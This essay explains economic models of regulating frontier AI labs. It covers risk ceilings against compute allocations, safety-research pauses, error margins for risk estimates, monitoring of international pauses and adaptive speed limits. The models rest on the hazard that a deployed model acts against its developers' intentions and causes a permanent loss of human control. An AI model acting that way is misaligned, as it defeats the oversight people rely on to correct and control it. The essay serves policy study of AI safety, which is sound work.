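*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), builds this contrast into a model of a single AI lab. The lab divides its compute among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. At full speed, the shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent, and total compute doubles every six months. The model starts when coding is fully automated and ends when AI outperforms top experts at virtually everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control.

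A model is dangerous for as long as the lab operates it, because it keeps getting chances to act against its developers' intentions. Gan calls this state hazard and measures it per month. Advancing to a stronger model is also dangerous, because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. This step hazard depends on how much capability the lab adds, not on how long the advance takes. A lab that spends twice as long on the same advance faces twice the state hazard but the same step hazard, unless it learns something useful in the extra time.

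Safety research provides that learning:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

The hazard is the monthly rate of catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, and S is the lab's stock of safety knowledge. The hazard halves whenever S rises by 0.69. Knowledge gained from one model also makes every later one safer. The regulator doesn't know how much a month of safety research adds to S, and has to write the rule before finding out.

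### Promising both a ceiling and a deadline

Gan's regulator wants to promise that the hazard will stay below a ceiling and that no stage of progress will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival can't catch up. In the central example, the ceiling is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling.

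In Gan's baseline, a month of safety research at the usual 5 percent of compute reduces all later hazard by 8.3 percent. Putting all compute into safety would multiply safety compute by 20 but the speed of learning by only 2.7, because Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute and that the rest has diminishing returns. At that top speed, each halving of the hazard takes 2.9 months, so the lab needs at least 17.2 months of research. It has 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of permitted delay.

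A lab that did only safety research for 30 months would still miss the ceiling if that research were less than 57 percent as productive as the baseline (17.2 ÷ 30). A regulator can't promise both the ceiling and the deadline without ruling this out.

The lab also has to develop its models in that time. Gan proposes that the lab spend all its compute on safety research for a year, without advancing capability, and then follow its original 18-month path. Because its compute has quadrupled, the capability research that used to take 50 percent of the total now takes 12.5 percent, and safety research gets the rest. The lab keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69 percent of the baseline. At exactly that level, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 8 percent, and at baseline productivity it is 2 percent. If the lab instead goes at full speed, the chance is 75 percent at baseline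 productivity, and would be higher if safety research were less productive. However, under Gan's plan customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service.

A lab that stayed at the ceiling for 30 months would run a total risk of about 77 percent. The plan's total risk is much lower because the hazard stays far below the ceiling until near the end.

The inputs are judgments rather than measurements. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the year of permitted delay all come from the AI Futures Project. The baseline productivity also comes indirectly from the group, because Gan set it so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk to 40 percent, the level the group expected from good regulation. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe.

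Gan reran the example with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, and the figures of 57 and 69 percent didn't change. But Gan lowered the ceiling to match each time, so the lab always had to cut the hazard by the same factor. The results depend more on whether safety knowledge stays useful. If half of it stops working as models become stronger, the learn-first plan needs research to be slightly more productive than the baseline. If stronger models also make safety research three times as productive, the best time to begin a one-year safety pause moves from the start to month 9.

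### Fixed allocations compared with a ceiling

Gan also compared simpler rules, each set to delay progress by at most 12 months. The table shows the chance of catastrophe under each rule if safety research is weaker or stronger than the baseline. Gan adjusted how dangerous the models are so that proceeding at full speed carries a 75 percent risk in every column.

| Rule | Quarter of baseline productivity | Half | Baseline | 1.5 times |
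|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for safety and customers | 59.7% | 40.3% | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| One-year pause, with the freed compute used for safety | 54.2% | 40.0% | 20.2% | 9.5% |
| More safety compute taken from customers, no delay | 67.6% | 60.1% | 45.9% | 34.0% |
| Older models for AI research | 87.1% | 81.4% | 68.2% | 54.7% |
| Risk ceiling | 99.5% | 95.8% | 64.5% | 14.9% |

The minimum shares leave 7.7 percent of compute for capability research and 25 percent for safety. At baseline productivity, they cut the risk by 59 percentage points, while the ceiling cuts it by 10.5. In this simulation, a lab under the ceiling runs at full speed until it reaches the limit in month 13, then slows just enough to stay below it. Most of the delay therefore comes when the lab is already operating dangerous models, so state hazard builds up. The minimum shares and the pause slow the lab earlier,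 when its models are weak and most of the danger is still to come, so new safety knowledge can reduce more of it.

This result reflects late compliance more than the ceiling itself. The learn-first plan has the same ceiling and the same year of delay, but leaves a risk of 2 percent instead of 64.5 percent. A regulator who sets only a ceiling lets the company choose either plan. The learn-first plan is also a fixed allocation of compute, so a regulator could require it directly.

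Weitzman's trade-off appears when the regulator sets the rules assuming baseline productivity in safety research and that assumption is wrong. The minimum shares still delay progress by 12 months, whatever happens to the risk. The ceiling delays progress by 25 months if safety research is half as productive as assumed, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. The longer delay may not make people safer. With full-speed risk held at 75 percent, the ceiling at half productivity raises the risk to 82 percent. If the models are instead as dangerous as in the baseline and only the research is weaker, full-speed risk is 94 percent, and the ceiling lowers it to 88 percent with a delay of 33 months.

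Fixed allocations can also increase the risk. If safety research achieves nothing, the minimum shares raise it by 5 points, because the lab spends longer at every level of capability without learning how to make its AI safer. Taking the compute from customers avoids this problem because it doesn't slow the lab. In a companion paper, Gan finds that taking it early in the period cuts the risk from 75 to 51 percent at baseline productivity.

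Both kinds of rule would leave more uncertain in practice than they do in Gan's model. Gan's regulator knows exactly how compute turns into capability, so a fixed compute allocation determines when capabilities arrive. Real estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much that a regulator would be unsure of the timing as well as the risk. Gan also assumes that assessors can measure the hazard, but a real risk ceiling would limit only their estimate of it.

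### An illustration of the margin each rule needs

A regulator can allow for these errors by setting a stricter limit. The example below uses invented numbers to compare how much stricter a compute cap and a risk threshold would have to be.

Suppose the regulator accepts a 5 percent chance that a model's real danger exceeds some level. It measures danger in powers of ten, so that a difference of 1 means ten times the danger. If the errors follow a bell curve, 5 percent of cases lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average. The margins are then:

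margin for a cap = 1.645 × spread + drift × years

margin for an estimate = 1.645 × error + bias

The spread is the standard deviation of danger among models trained with the same compute, and the drift is how much more dangerous such models become each year as methods improve. The bias is how far risk estimates fall below the true risk on average, and the error is the standard deviation of the estimates around the true risk after correcting for that bias.

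Suppose the spread is 0.5, the drift 0.5 a year, the error 0.8 and the bias 0.2. At first the cap needs a margin of 1.645 × 0.5 = 0.82, so the danger of the typical model at the cap has to be about 1/7 of the chosen level. The estimate needs a margin of 1.645 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.52, so the risk threshold has to be 1/33 of that level.

| Years since the regulator set the cap | Margin for the cap | Margin for the estimate |
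|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 times | 33 times |
| 1 | 21 times | 33 times |
| 1.4 | 33 times | 33 times |
| 2 | 66 times | 33 times |
| 3 | 210 times | 33 times |

The cap needs the smaller margin for about 1.4 years. This period falls to eight months with twice the drift, and rises to three years if estimates are ten times too low on average (a bias of 1). A regulator who accepts only a 0.1 percent chance of exceeding the level has to allow for 3.09 standard deviations instead of 1.645. This favours the cap because it has less scatter, and its advantage then lasts about two and a quarter years.

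The spread matters most at the start. If it were 1.0 instead of 0.5, the estimate would need the smaller margin from the first day. Nobody can yet measure the spread for catastrophic danger, and a bell curve may be the wrong shape if dangerous abilities appear suddenly. A regulator that knew the size of the drift could cancel it by lowering the cap each year.

With a margin of this size, the regulator in Gan's example would have to set the ceiling on estimated hazard 33 times lower to be confident that the real hazard was below 0.0492. The lab would then need about five more halvings, which would take another 15 months at top speed. It would need 32 months of safety research in total, but the period lasts only 30. At baseline productivity, the two promises are therefore compatible if assessors can measure risk exactly, but not if they need this margin.

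### When a rival keeps going

So far the rival has appeared only as a deadline. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country that is six months behind the leader and racing at full speed. At first, the follower gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower has fewer and fewer ideas left to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. The follower's safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's does at full speed.

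The table shows the chance that either country causes a catastrophe when only the leader follows a rule. In the middle column, the first country to finish ends the danger from both, perhaps by using its AI defensively. In the last column, both countries continue until they finish.

| Rule for the leader | First to finish ends the danger | Both continue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% |
| Risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
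| Older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Minimum shares (5% capability research, 25% safety) | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |

With the follower racing, the ceiling raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent, although it would lower the leader's risk from 75 to 65 percent if the follower didn't exist. The leader slows down late, when capability is already high, and the follower has time to almost catch up in capability despite having much less safety knowledge. The follower's contribution to the global risk rises from 13 to 47 percentage points.

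Here too, the ceiling does badly because the leader reacts late. A leader that pauses at the start leaves a global risk of 29 percent, but it would be overtaken if it paused for more than a year. The results also depend heavily on whether the danger from the second country ends when the first one finishes. If it doesn't, even the best rule in the table leaves a risk of 86 percent. In that case, a rule that binds only the leader achieves little, whether it limits compute or risk.

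Companies in the same country face a similar problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that race for commercial leadership and finish in 18 months. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend the race to 69 months and cut the risk from 75 to 4 percent. A lab that slows down alone achieves much less, because its competitors slow down only part of the way. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. In Gan's model the accord therefore doesn't slow the race, although the audits could lower the risk if they led to more safety work.

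Gan puts the global risk at 27 percent if both countries pause for a year and continue safety research, and at 7 percent if they do so for two years, provided that the first to finish ends the danger. But the pause becomes harder to sustain over time because each country keeps adding chips, so one that secretly resumed research would advance faster the later it began. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year, and 5.7 months after two. The leader would have to discover the breach and respond within that time.

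Gan uses a simple game to estimate how long the agreement can last. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both cooperate, 3.2 if it resumes research and the other doesn't respond, and 1.0 if both race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32 percent, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5. As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to maintain that chance, which makes monitoring more expensive. After 18.9 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than either country gains from cooperating. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last at least 31.8 months, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the limit falls to 10.9 months.

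These dates are illustrations, because Gan had no evidence for the payoffs. They also assume milder risks than the rest of the scenario. With the risks used elsewhere in the scenario, the agreement would work only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower get ahead than restart its own programme, so its threat to respond wouldn't deter cheating.

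The finding that response time shrinks is more robust than any particular date, because it follows from the growth of compute during the pause. Limiting only research or training runs would not solve this problem. Limiting each country's total stock of chips would address it directly, though inspectors would also have to find hidden chips.

### A limit that changes with the evidence

Gan's regulator commits to a rule before learning how productive safety research is. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, ask what a regulator should do if it can keep learning. In their model, a firm can scale up a technology but can't reverse it. Scaling up reveals whether the technology is dangerous, but risks causing harm. Waiting may also reveal the danger, but delays the benefits. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks, either because other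 people bear some of the harm or because it gains more from success.

The regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or how much risk it wants to take, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule with the best worst-case result. They prove that this rule is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator sets a maximum level for each date and changes later maximums as evidence arrives. Each maximum is the level the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and it doesn't tax the firm for staying below that level.

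If the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't, the regulator can't do better than to choose the path itself. If the firm knows more, it may decide to go slower than the limit. Since the firm is more willing to take risks than the regulator, any news bad enough to slow the firm would have slowed the regulator too. The firm's private knowledge can therefore only improve the result, because the firm may use it to slow down but not to exceed the limit.

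Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), explains why a tax is less dependable than a hard limit, despite what Weitzman called economists' "vague preference toward indirect control by prices". In the worst case, a firm slowly grows more confident because nothing has gone wrong. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a technology is dangerous, and a dangerous one has a 10 percent chance of causing a visible accident each year. After five years without one, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls to 37 percent. A firm willing to proceed at 40 percent would go ahead, but a regulator that insisted on 10 percent would have to wait 21 years. A hard limit would stop the firm in the meantime, while a tax might be too low to do so.

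Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, among rules with this guarantee, only the adaptive limit would never give the regulator a reason to abandon it later. A firm therefore can't hold back in the hope of a more lenient rule. The result still holds if waiting gives people time to make the technology safer, an assumption that brings the model closer to Gan's.

This supports setting a hard limit rather than granting permission based on the company's own risk estimate. It doesn't support leaving a cap at 10^24 FLOP for decades, since the best limit rises or falls with the evidence. The regulator still has to estimate risk, because its beliefs determine the level of the limit. The guarantee covers mistakes about what the company knows and wants, but if the regulator is too optimistic about the technology, the limit will be too high.

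The model also has only one firm, and its regulator can observe and limit the technology's level directly, which a regulator can't do with a compute cap.
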